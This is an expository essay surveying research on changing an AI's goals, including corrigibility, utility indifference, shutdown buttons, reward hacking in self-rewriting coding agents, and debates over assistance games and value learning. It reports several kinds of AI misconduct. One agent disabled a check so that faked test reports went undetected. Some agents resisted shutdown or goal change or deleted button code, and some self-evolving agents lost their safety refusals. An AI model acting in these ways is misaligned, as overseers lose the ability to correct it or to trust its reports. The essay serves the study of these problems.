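Reading the lines of code that state the goal would not be enough to verify the change. An AI might change its goal but also hide a program that restores the old one later. Its new self would not want this and would search for such a program, as the AI in the story does. The programmers would also have to worry about a hidden program, and their suspicion would make an honest change less valuable to the AI. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could publish its code, rewrite it to be more transparent, or submit it to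 a trusted program that reveals only the utility function. A neural network would be harder to inspect because it has no line of code that states its goal.

Somebody also has to check that the new goal is the right one. The AI in the story writes "human programmers' desires" into its utility function, but Miller and colleagues do not explain how it defines them. The programmers must judge the AI's description of what people want, which they could not write themselves. In Christiano's proposal, H makes this judgment with unlimited time and computing power. Real programmers would have to make it while they could still switch the AI off, because Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is by far the most powerful agent to keep its original goal.

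The incentive for an AI to change its own goals does not specifically favor kindness. An AI that must divide $100 with someone could give itself a strong aversion to getting less than $80, so that the other side settles for $20. It may also choose not to make itself completely honest. For example, it might be defending a castle that could be strong or weak. If everyone knows it cannot lie, its silence reveals that the castle is weak, and an attacker destroys the castle. An attacker who knows the AI can lie remains unsure and only raids the fields.

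A new goal might not last, either. In another example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. A stronger AI, whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because they expect the gain in thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of all paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer has now agreed to two changes that each looked good at the time, and it works against its original goal. Human welfare could disappear from a mixed goal in the same way.

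The AI could prevent this with a clause that forbids any later change that would be worse according to its original goal. Partners would then trust it less, because the clause makes it easier to undo the new goal in favor of the original one. A clause that protected the new goal instead would be safer for people.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues argue that the thesis fails in some environments, because a more intelligent AI will see more advantages in changing its goal. They agree with Omohundro on the main point, which is that the AI still uses its old goal to decide whether to make the change.

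### Making an agent indifferent to the change

Designers could also try to remove the AI's reasons to resist a new goal without giving it any reason to seek one. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would try to gain control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation instead.

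The same method can be used for a button that changes an AI's goal from U_X to U_Y. LessWrong's *utility indifference* explains why it is not enough to tell the AI to maximize U_X before the button is pressed and U_Y afterwards. The designers can't foresee the best that the AI could achieve under each function, so they can't scale the two to be equally attractive. The AI would then try to bring about whichever state of the button promised it more. Armstrong therefore adds a compensation θ:

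U = U_X if nobody presses the button,

U = U_Y + θ if somebody does,

where θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y].

Each maximum is the highest expected utility the AI could reach with its available actions. Suppose it could expect 1,000,000 from making paperclips and 200 from serving human welfare. Then θ is 999,800, and the AI expects 1,000,000 whether or not someone presses the button. After the change, no action can affect θ, so the AI maximizes expected U_Y.

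*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops several such methods for agents that see only part of their surroundings. One aim is a seamless transition, in which the agent acts as if it did not expect its reward function to change. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the methods work even when people do not otherwise fully understand what the agent's reward implies.

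This makes indifference attractive to designers who have only a crude goal, because they could start the AI with that goal and replace it once they had worked out a better one. But they would still have to find the better goal, a task the 2012 commenter's trigger was supposed to leave to someone else. Until they pressed the button, the AI would pursue the crude goal. It would not kill the operator to protect that goal from change, but it might still kill the operator for other reasons, such as needing the building for something else.

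An AI that acts as if its goals will not change also does not prepare for the change. It might sell a hospital for scrap metal an hour before it adopts the goal of human welfare, and people would lose the hospital even though the compensation covers the AI's own loss.

How the compensation is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version for a shutdown button, in which the AI receives whatever it would have expected at the moment it reached the button. If that is 90 and the AI could get 95 by avoiding the button, it will avoid the button or turn itself into an agent that doesn't have one. If avoiding the button gave it only 89, it would allow the shutdown. One possible fix is to base the compensation on what the AI would get by avoiding shutdown.

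Self-modification is a problem even when the compensation is exact. Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires the AI to want to keep the button working when it can rewrite itself. An AI that expects 1,000,000 whether or not the button is pressed doesn't want this. It will delete the button's code if that saves a little memory, and it has no reason to build the button into any helpers it creates.

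*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied utility functions meant to make an agent shut down safely when someone pressed a button. The agent should not prevent or cause the press, and it should pass the shutdown behavior on to new subsystems and rewritten versions of itself. The paper concluded that no proposal had yet met all these requirements, and called even this simple problem "wide-open".

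Another approach is to give the AI several possible utility functions and let it learn which is right. The AI might then try to influence what it learns, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection. He reports a full solution for agents that use a probability distribution over utility functions. Such an agent can treat people's answers as evidence. If it words a question to get the answer "paperclips", it knows that the answer is weak evidence of what people value, so it gains nothing from the wording. Armstrong cautioned that nobody yet knew of general agents with these features. For agents that change their utility functions in other ways, he adapted his earlier indifference method.

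## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need a proof that each rewrite is beneficial before making it, and nobody can supply one for most changes to real software. Researchers have therefore built programs that try out changes to their own code and measure the results on a test that people chose in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main example.

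The program is a coding agent, which consists of a large language model and ordinary Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agent can rewrite the Python code but not the model. The researchers also fixed the score, which is the share of programming tasks an agent solves, and the procedure that chooses which agents to develop further. Each round has five steps:

1. The procedure picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
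2. Another language model reads the record of a task that the agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has *n* working children is picked with a probability proportional to

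*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

For example, an agent that solves half of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen next. Giving weaker agents a chance helps because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their parents.

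Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

| Agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent if the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent without an archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

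The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still informative. Agents improved more when the improved versions wrote the later changes, which suggests that the agents had become better at rewriting themselves.

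Most of the useful changes were ordinary engineering, such as replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. On SWE-bench, these changes also helped a newer language model, which solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks with the new code and 19.0 per cent with the original. On Polyglot, the gains were little more than one percentage point after the model was switched, so some of the changes may have suited only one model. Many rewrites failed completely, and only 51.3 per cent of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

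The score stayed the same throughout, but this is not evidence that the agents preserved their goals. In Omohundro's argument, an agent compares possible rewrites by its own utility function. Here, the researchers' procedure compared them, using a score that the agents were not allowed to change. An agent that rewrote its instructions to produce poetry would have scored badly and had few descendants.

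Later systems changed other parts of the loop. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent can compare its runs on several tasks, or study another agent's run on the same task, before editing itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. Both systems still measure progress by performance on tasks people chose.

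### Raising the score without doing the task

A benchmark score is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The scoring rule may be wrong, or the agent may find a flaw in its environment that lets it bypass the task. These problems overlap because the scoring rule and the environment together define the task.

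Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of an agent raising its score without meeting the goal when they used their system for something other than solving programming tasks. Their language model sometimes generated reports of passing tests that had never been run, and they gave agents a score of up to 2 for preventing this. One agent scored 1.67 with a real but partial fix. Another scored 2 after only two rewrites, although the model could still generate false reports. The agent had changed its own code so that the check no longer detected them, despite an instruction not to interfere with what the check relied on.

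This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which increases its count of wins without playing chess. A procedure that simply kept whatever scored highest would have selected the false solution over the partial one. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that cheating was more common when the code was visible. In the main benchmark runs, they inspected the records and code changes and found no sign that agents had tailored their code to particular hidden tests.

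Agents often improve a measured score without improving performance on the real task, even when they do not rewrite themselves. In an earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), agents that optimized other programs did this in 73.8 per cent of cases on one benchmark and 46.8 per cent on another. These figures may include honest attempts that failed to carry over to the real task, as well as deliberate use of loopholes.

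Self-modification does not always make this worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrote the code around a language model carrying out AI research tasks. The models, tasks, budget per task and rule for accepting rewrites stayed fixed. The agent saw a public score while it worked, but the system accepted rewrites based on a separate grade on hidden data. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the hidden grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

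The researchers then tested the agents on a different task, writing small programs for graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers checked whether the speedup survived when they used the program to train a neural network. By their measure, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent with the original agent to 32 per cent with the final one, although no one had selected for this. The rate for the engineers' agent was 39 per cent.

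This is a fall from 21 to 12 of 38 test cases along a single line of descent, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is a reminder the system added to the agent's prompts that hidden data would determine its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalize.

The final agent also included a fix for a faulty scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The fix was sensible, but it means the code being revised could affect how a hidden score was calculated. With the same kind of access, a less helpful rewrite could raise its own score.

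The experiment also only partly tested self-modification, because the engineers' agent wrote all the rewrites and did not itself change. In a later test, one of the rewritten agents wrote them instead. Its runs had an average final grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent, but three runs of each were too few to tell whether one agent was better.

Running hidden tests on every version takes a lot of time and money. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) had a language model compare pairs of proposed changes and saved the hidden tests for the most promising versions. Their system did better on Polyglot than earlier ones while using less time and money. But a version can then advance partly because its code looks good to the language model, the weakness Armstrong illustrated with marketing worlds.

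### Behavior that the score leaves out

An agent may also change in ways that its score does not measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents became less safe as they improved at ordinary tasks. They looked separately at changes to an agent's memory, workflow, tools and language model weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

In the memory experiment, an agent worked through three rounds of programming problems and stored the strategies it learned. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search ran for 20 rounds, changing how another agent combined calls to its language model and keeping what worked best on a coding test. The model weights stayed fixed in both experiments. Shao and colleagues then gave the agents requests for harmful code.

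| What changed | Requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which could be the most harmful one when the request was harmful.

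A simulated customer service agent shows how a crude measure of success can make an agent's behavior less safe. Its behavior was stable for the first 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, which it stored in memory. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety score had collapsed, although no one had changed its model or told it to give money away.

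Shao and colleagues also wrote memories by hand to test this effect in sales, service, medicine and finance. Given these memories, several leading models acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases, while none did so without them. The test shows that a record of past success easily misleads the models, but it did not measure how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

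To test how agents make and use tools, the researchers gave them a harmless task that might lead them to write a new tool, then a similar task in which security mattered. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. The researchers did not compare them with agents that could not make tools, so the result shows that agents write and use tools carelessly but does not show that making tools makes them less safe.

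When language models changed their own weights by training on tasks they had generated, every model tested became less safe. The decline was gradual in two models that the researchers followed for 200 steps. It occurred even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. A short period of safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, also below its original score.

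*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests that the problem with memory persists as agents gain experience. Agents in a simulated household stored experiences only from harmless tasks, but harmful requests soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

These agents lost some of their safety training without comparing the old behavior with the new. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues modeled would use its current utility function to compare the two before changing itself. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tries to build a similar check into agents that learn from rewards. The agents that Shao and colleagues tested had no such check, and refusing harmful requests did not improve their results on ordinary tasks.

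Reward hacking fell in the experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, although the score didn't measure it either. The difference may be that solutions that generalize to hidden data are less likely to depend on a loophole, so selecting for generalization discourages reward hacking. A designer who relies on a crude score would have to know in advance which unmeasured qualities it happens to favor.

### Learning from recorded judgments

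Some experiments have gone beyond programming to tasks that involve human judgment. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that a program can also rewrite the part of its code that decides what to improve. The language models and tests stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the procedure for choosing parent programs. The new system's gains on the Polyglot coding benchmark were comparable to the original's.

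Another task was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. The starting program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the later gain came from fixing the format. After 100 rounds, the best programs typically got 71 per cent right on papers set aside for testing, compared with 63 per cent for an existing hand-built reviewer. The programs had dropped general instructions to be rigorous and used checklists and decision rules instead.

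This is the closest any of these experiments comes to learning what people value, but the programs improved by matching decisions people had already made. If reviewers favored fashionable topics, a program with the same bias would score higher than one that corrected for it. An indirect specification requires something not in the records, such as what the reviewers would decide after a century of reflection.

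A self-rewriting program in these experiments does not need to predict what its designers want, because the procedure scores each version and keeps whatever scores well. Christiano's outer AI cannot learn H's answer by this kind of trial and error, because nobody can run H to get the scores. It has to predict the answer before it hands over control.

The experiments also did not reward programs for adopting human values. Two coding agents that solve the same tasks get the same score, even if one would protect people and the other would harm them. So it is not evidence against the 2012 commenter's suggestion that no agent replaced its goal with a friendly one.

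Another task in *Hyperagents* is closer to self-replacement, because the program had to write a goal for a different agent. It wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, which then learned by trial and error. The program practiced on rewards for walking forward, and the researchers then tested it on a new task, getting the robot's torso as high as possible. Its rewards usually led the robot to jump. The robot scored 0.372 with these rewards and 0.348 with a reward for torso height. So an agent with a different goal did better by the original measure, which is what a self-replacement scheme relies on. But people had chosen that measure and a simulator could calculate it in every trial, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a successor is friendly.

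## Whether an approximately right goal corrects itself

Any goal people give a powerful AI may contain mistakes they have not noticed. Some writers think even a small mistake would ruin the result. Others think an AI with a nearly right goal would repair the remaining mistakes or let people do so, in which case a crude specification only has to be close enough.

### Values that a goal leaves out

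In January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that losing just one of the many separate things people value could make the future worthless. His main example is boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. An AI with every human value except this one might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. An AI that valued the feeling of discovery, but not discovery itself, might fill the world with minds that feel they have just discovered something but never have. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one omission would be this serious, but not that every omission would be.

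He also explained why the AI would not notice anything wrong. To see endless repetition as a failure, it would need a standard by which repetition is bad, and that standard exists only in human brains.

Some readers disagreed. One argued that competing minds have to keep exploring, so something like boredom would survive because it is useful. This may be true in a world with many rivals, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a single AI that has none. Another reader brought up Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose rule for judging positions had about 8,000 parts. If its engineers lost them all, they could work out a new set from the aim of winning. Someone replied that this would not help a Deep Blue that cared about the 8,000 parts for their own sake. The exchange suggests that an AI can restore a missing value if its goal includes a deeper aim that leads back to that value, and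 that otherwise it has no reason to.

### A theorem about omission

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the worry mathematically. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives an AI a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L. The AI then gradually changes the world to make the proxy as high as resources allow.

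In their example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. If all four start at 5, they reach that limit and utility is 20. Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only ad revenue and engagement into the proxy. The proxy is highest when these two reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which lowers utility to about 14.1.

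The loss can be far worse if a neglected attribute has further to fall. Imagine a town with one budget for roads and clean air. Let *r* and *a* be their condition, with zero meaning acceptable, and let the budget require that *r* + *a* ≤ 0. The residents' utility is

U = −(2^(−*r*) + 2^(−*a*)),

so each further unit of decline hurts twice as much as the one before. The roads are bad at the start, and the town tells an AI to improve them.

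| Roads (the proxy) | Clean air | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 6 | −6 | −64.0 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024.0 |

The AI does a lot of good at first, which might persuade the town to leave it running.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the final loss can exceed any limit, whichever attributes the proxy mentions. One condition is that, for any chosen level of utility, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. (Formally, the set of possible states with at least a given utility must be compact.) The town meets this condition because the harm from dirty air keeps growing. If utility were simply *r* + *a*, the AI could make any even trade between roads and air without hurting residents.

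At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. If clean air could not go below −3, the town would end up no worse off than it began. Finally, the AI must keep pushing the proxy toward its maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works on reducing the damage from a misspecified goal by limiting how hard an AI optimizes.

A goal can also be slightly wrong without omitting anything. If the town's AI gives clean air half its proper weight, it stops at *r* = 0.5, where utility is −2.12 instead of the maximum of −2. If the weight is a hundred times too small, the AI still stops, at about *r* = 3.3, where utility is −10.1. The theorem supports Yudkowsky's claim about missing values, but it does not show that every small error is fatal. Someone who lists everything people value and gets the weights roughly right may do quite well.

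Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies for designers who cannot list every attribute that matters. The AI could leave every omitted attribute as it is, though it would somehow have to avoid affecting things nobody has told it about. Or a person could keep changing the proxy as the world changes. In the town, this person would let the AI improve the roads until *r* = 0 and then switch it off, because from that point a unit of road is worth no more than a unit of air.

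This repeated correction is guaranteed to help only if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the AI could be wasteful, it might badly pollute the air for a tiny improvement in the roads, and the safest policy would be to switch it off at once. The AI must also let the person change its proxy, but an agent that preserves its goals would interfere.

### The programmers' goal as evidence

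Eight years before he wrote about fragility, Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would accept such corrections. A summary of the proposal, *Creating Friendly AI*, explains that an ordinary goal system can repair its subgoals by learning more. For example, an AI whose goal is to cure a patient will stop giving a drug once it learns that the drug doesn't work. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to correct mistakes in its highest goals too, and even in the philosophy behind them. It would treat what the programmers wrote as evidence of what they meant, rather than treat its current goals as "correct by definition".

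Suppose the programmers write "make people smile", and the AI thinks they are equally likely to have meant smiles or happiness. It proposes to paralyze everyone's face in a grin, and they object. If the probability of an objection was 0.99 given that they meant happiness and 0.01 given that they meant smiles, the AI now gives happiness a probability of 0.99. An AI whose fixed goal was smiles would treat the same objection as an obstacle.

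According to a June 2002 mailing-list reply to questions about the proposal, such an AI should understand the wish for it to be the best AI that any team of programmers could have made it. The reply adds that the AI would need "appropriate content" as well as the right structure. In the example, the programmers' mistake was repairable only if they had built the AI to consider happiness among the possible meanings and to treat an objection as a sign of what they meant.

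### The basin of attraction

Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, which shares its title with the paper by Soares and colleagues, makes a similar claim about an AI that people can correct. He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe an AI that also keeps people informed, avoids unpleasant surprises and helps them find out whether they built the right AI.

Christiano has in mind an agent that does what its overseer would want in the short term. It switches off when the overseer presses the shutdown button because the overseer wants it to, so its designers do not have to balance its incentives, as they would with utility indifference. Christiano suspected that powerful AI would typically have goals about its own utility function, because an overseer has wishes about what the AI's goals should be. Omohundro had treated such goals as an obscure exception to goal preservation.

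An agent normally builds successors that share its own preferences, including any mistakes in them, whereas a corrigible agent builds successors that share its overseer's preferences. The corrigible agent may have only a rough idea of what these are, but it knows the overseer would like that idea to improve. If a corrigible AI starts out misjudging 20 per cent of the overseer's wishes, and each redesign removes half of the errors, it will misjudge about 0.6 per cent after five redesigns. An agent that preserved its preferences would still misjudge 20 per cent.

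Christiano calls the region of goals that lead to this improvement a broad basin of attraction, because goals that start anywhere in it end up in the same place. He concluded that a "good enough formalization" might suffice. But he did not expect anyone to find a specification of corrigibility that was both simple and useful in a program. He expected an AI to learn corrigibility while people supervised its reasoning, so he was not optimistic about a short formal definition.

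The argument assumes that the AI can recognize the wishes that matter for correction before it understands people well. Christiano thinks this is easy, since an AI needs little knowledge of people to predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine off, or that people don't want to be lied to. Yudkowsky suggested that this looks easy only to a human. Christiano replied that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising the deception.

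He called his argument rambling and not at all formal. He acknowledged that some small changes to an AI would take it out of the basin, and that an AI that learned to be corrigible might fail in situations unlike its training. If an AI accepted correction only because it shared the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values would make the two adversaries. He expected the same if the AI inferred people's values by a method slightly different from the one they would endorse on reflection.

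A commenter on the essay described how an agent that reasons with probabilities might stay in the basin. It would be certain that its goal is to do what people would want if they knew everything relevant that it knows, but uncertain what that is. It would not count wishes it had produced by deception. It would also distrust plans that looked unusually good. If an agent compares 1,000 equally good plans and its estimates contain random errors, the best-looking plan will on average appear about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With a million plans, it will appear about 4.9 standard deviations better. The commenter therefore wanted the agent to judge each plan by a pessimistic estimate, and to be more pessimistic the more plans it searched.

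This precaution reduces the danger that Armstrong described with his marketing worlds. But the commenter also made the agent completely certain of some things, including that it is not human and that its goal is what humans want, so no evidence could change those beliefs. The commenter admitted that it is hard to define who counts as human in the long term, and the agent could not learn from people whom a bad definition left out.

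### What critics say about the basin

Jeremy Gillen's essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which engineers test a design, find a problem, work out its cause and fix it. They need a corrigible AI because an AI that isn't corrigible has reasons to interfere with this process. On this view, corrigibility removes an obstacle to repair, but it doesn't help with faults that people fail to find or understand.

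A reader who agreed with Gillen pointed out that an AI meant to pursue human flourishing will correct its mistakes about whatever goal training actually gave it. If training taught it a distorted version of flourishing, it will get better at pursuing that version. Another critic doubted that corrigibility is stable, and would keep doubting it until someone works out how an AI can keep its motivation while it learns, reflects and revises its basic concepts.

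*The limits of corrigibility* objects that, outside a few simple cases, a strongly corrigible AI has to work out human values, especially if its decisions are powerful and have long-term effects. For instance, an AI may know that its overseer will reject a plan if the costs are presented first and accept it if the benefits are, even though every statement in both presentations is true. To avoid manipulating the overseer, the AI needs some view of how the overseer ought to reach the decision. Simple requests such as switching off don't raise this difficulty, so the basin of attraction is smaller but still exists.

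Wei Dai asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* whether human values might have a basin of attraction, so that an AI starting with roughly those values would move closer to them. An AI that shared most of our values might also share our wish to correct the ones it got wrong. One discussant guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and very narrow in others. That seems likely, since an AI that undervalued music could learn its value from people, but an AI with no interest in what people think could not.

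### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms based a strategy on the basin in 2024. *0. CAST*, the overview of his essay series, argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only target, and that training it as one of many desirable properties is probably a bad idea. A second goal, such as curing cancer, would give the AI a reason to resist a shutdown that delayed the cure. Harms defines a corrigible agent as one that regards itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its "principal", the person or group in charge, the power to fix its flaws.

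Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility the only goal of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. The model would empower designated people to guide, correct and control it, instead of being given a fixed set of values. Corrigibility is simpler than human values, so designers have less to get exactly right. Potham and Harms also hope that an AI that narrowly missed corrigibility would help people bring it closer to the target, whereas an AI that narrowly missed human values might resist them.

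No experiment has shown that the target is this forgiving. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work has followed, and no benchmarks or training runs test the idea. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms defends the strategy as the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control, while Gillen doubts that trying it would make such an AI behave any better on an early attempt. Harms has since written that conversations with Gillen and others led him to notice flaws in the proposal, and that parts of it need at least a serious update.

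Even a perfectly corrigible AI would let its principal choose its goals. This suits designers who cannot specify human values, but if the AI takes the wrong person for its principal, or the right person wants something terrible, the mistake is very hard to undo.

### When the AI has learned all it can

Other researchers hope to make an AI correctable by keeping it uncertain about its goal. Stuart Russell and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley developed one such approach, the assistance game. The AI's goal is to maximize a person's utility function, which it doesn't know and learns about from what the person does. If the person reaches for the off switch, the AI takes this as a sign that it was about to do something the person wouldn't want.

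Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this gives the AI only a temporary reason to defer. In its example, the AI considers three possible utility functions, U1, U2 and U3. It has begun to optimize U1 when its programmers approach the shutdown button. The AI concludes that U1 is wrong and that U2 and U3 are equally likely. If it concentrates on one of these two, it can score 10 on that function but 0 on the other. A compromise scores 6 on both. The AI also believes that people, left to themselves, would score 7 on the right one.

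| Option | Score the AI expects |
|---|---|
| Keep optimizing U1 | 0 |
| Switch to U2, or to U3 | 5 |
| Compromise between U2 and U3 | 6 |
| Shut down and let people act | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right at a cost of 1, then optimize it | 9 |

The AI would let people switch it off if it lacked the last option, even though it considers them worse at optimizing than itself, but it resists when that option is available. It can resist before it finishes learning, because an AI that can foresee becoming certain already has a reason to protect itself.

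Resistance would do little harm if the AI were really going to learn what people want, but it could finish learning and still be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog, illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is uncertain only about what that color is. People try to persuade it to shut down, since they know their favorite color and it doesn't. The AI asks them, learns that the color is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips.

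Designers couldn't fix this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people. The AI would defer only if it thought that people tend to act well by the right function, whatever that is, and this same connection would let it learn from their behavior. If it believed there was no connection, it would have no reason to defer, and would eventually stop looking for evidence and maximize the average of the functions it still considered possible. The designers also couldn't count on replacing the rule by which the AI learns. The AI would judge the new rule by what it expected to want under the old one, and would resist the change, much as a paperclip maximizer would resist a new goal.

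### The reply from assistance games

In his reply to Alexander's post, Russell said he thought the paperclip example described an AI that was completely certain of a very bad goal. He thought this could happen only if its designers had told it that people want paperclips in one of three colors and could not possibly want anything else. He expected an AI with broader initial beliefs to keep learning, act cautiously and ask permission. When unsure how a person would react to a plan, it would announce the plan and allow the person to switch it off. If the AI only wanted to go on watching, and this was guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with letting it.

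Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops asking questions when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs, which he expected to be far from what people value under any learning rule known today. Watching would also be dangerous if the AI was preparing to act on its conclusions and had taken steps to avoid being switched off.

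Russell also argued that a small remaining error would be tolerable. If people get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they would have had from an AI with exactly the right goal, they will probably do far better than they would on their own. This is true, but "small" here means that little utility is lost. The town's goal of improving roads might differ from the right goal by a single omitted word, and the result could still be a disaster. Russell's argument helps only if the learning rule leaves errors like giving clean air the wrong weight, not errors like leaving it out.

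Alexander had remarked that assistance games seem to move the problem up a level, because someone still has to write the rules for inferring what people want. Russell compared this to calculating the square root of an enormous number, where writing down a method and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human values would almost certainly be much simpler than the values themselves, but he thought nobody knew such a rule. Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but people have no comparable way to check an AI's conclusion about what they ought to want.

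One commenter thought that critics were asking for the impossible, because a rational agent will eventually notice that people are sometimes confused or untruthful, and should then treat what they say only as data. The commenter argued that by then the agent should understand people's values at least as well as they do. This is reasonable if the AI's learning rule is sound, but otherwise people would lose control of the AI once it treated what they say only as data.

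### Where the mistake lies

Alexander thought the crux of the disagreement was whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct. The answer depends on where its designers made their mistake.

| Mistake | Example | Effect of more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI's current guess about values | It thinks people prefer blue, and they prefer red | Corrects the mistake |
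| In the range of values it considers | It gives no probability to anything but paperclips | None |
| In how it interprets evidence | It takes objections as a sign of approval | Can make the mistake worse |
| In whose wishes it counts | It defers to the wrong person | Improves its service to the wrong person |

Evidence can correct even a very bad guess. Suppose the AI gives the right values a probability of one in a million, and each observation is ten times as likely if those values are right as if the alternative it considers most likely is right. After six observations the two are equally probable, and after nine the right values are about a thousand times as probable. But a probability that starts at zero stays there no matter what the AI observes. And if the AI misinterprets the evidence, so that each observation seems a tenth as likely under the right values as under the alternative,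 each one lowers the probability it gives the right values.

Russell relies on the AI starting with broad beliefs about what people might value, but these beliefs don't cover how the AI should interpret behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that the AI cannot learn this from behavior alone, so its designers have to supply an assumption about how people's behavior relates to their values.

The same distinction explains why fragility and the basin of attraction can both be real. Yudkowsky's example of an AI without boredom has a fixed list of values and consults nothing outside the list that could reveal a missing item. Christiano's agent keeps consulting its overseer, who can supply the missing item. But if it consults the wrong overseer, or has a faulty idea of what consulting one means, it converges on different values. Likewise, in Christiano's 2012 definition, H can correct a mistaken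 view of ethics but not a mistake in the definition of H.

Designers might make the AI accept correction even when it is confident the correction is wrong. Arbital suggests that such an AI would have to expect its reasoning about its own goal to go wrong, even after accounting for that expectation. Arbital compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveler choosing between two cities that the one chosen will be fatal. Nobody has turned this suggestion into a working design.

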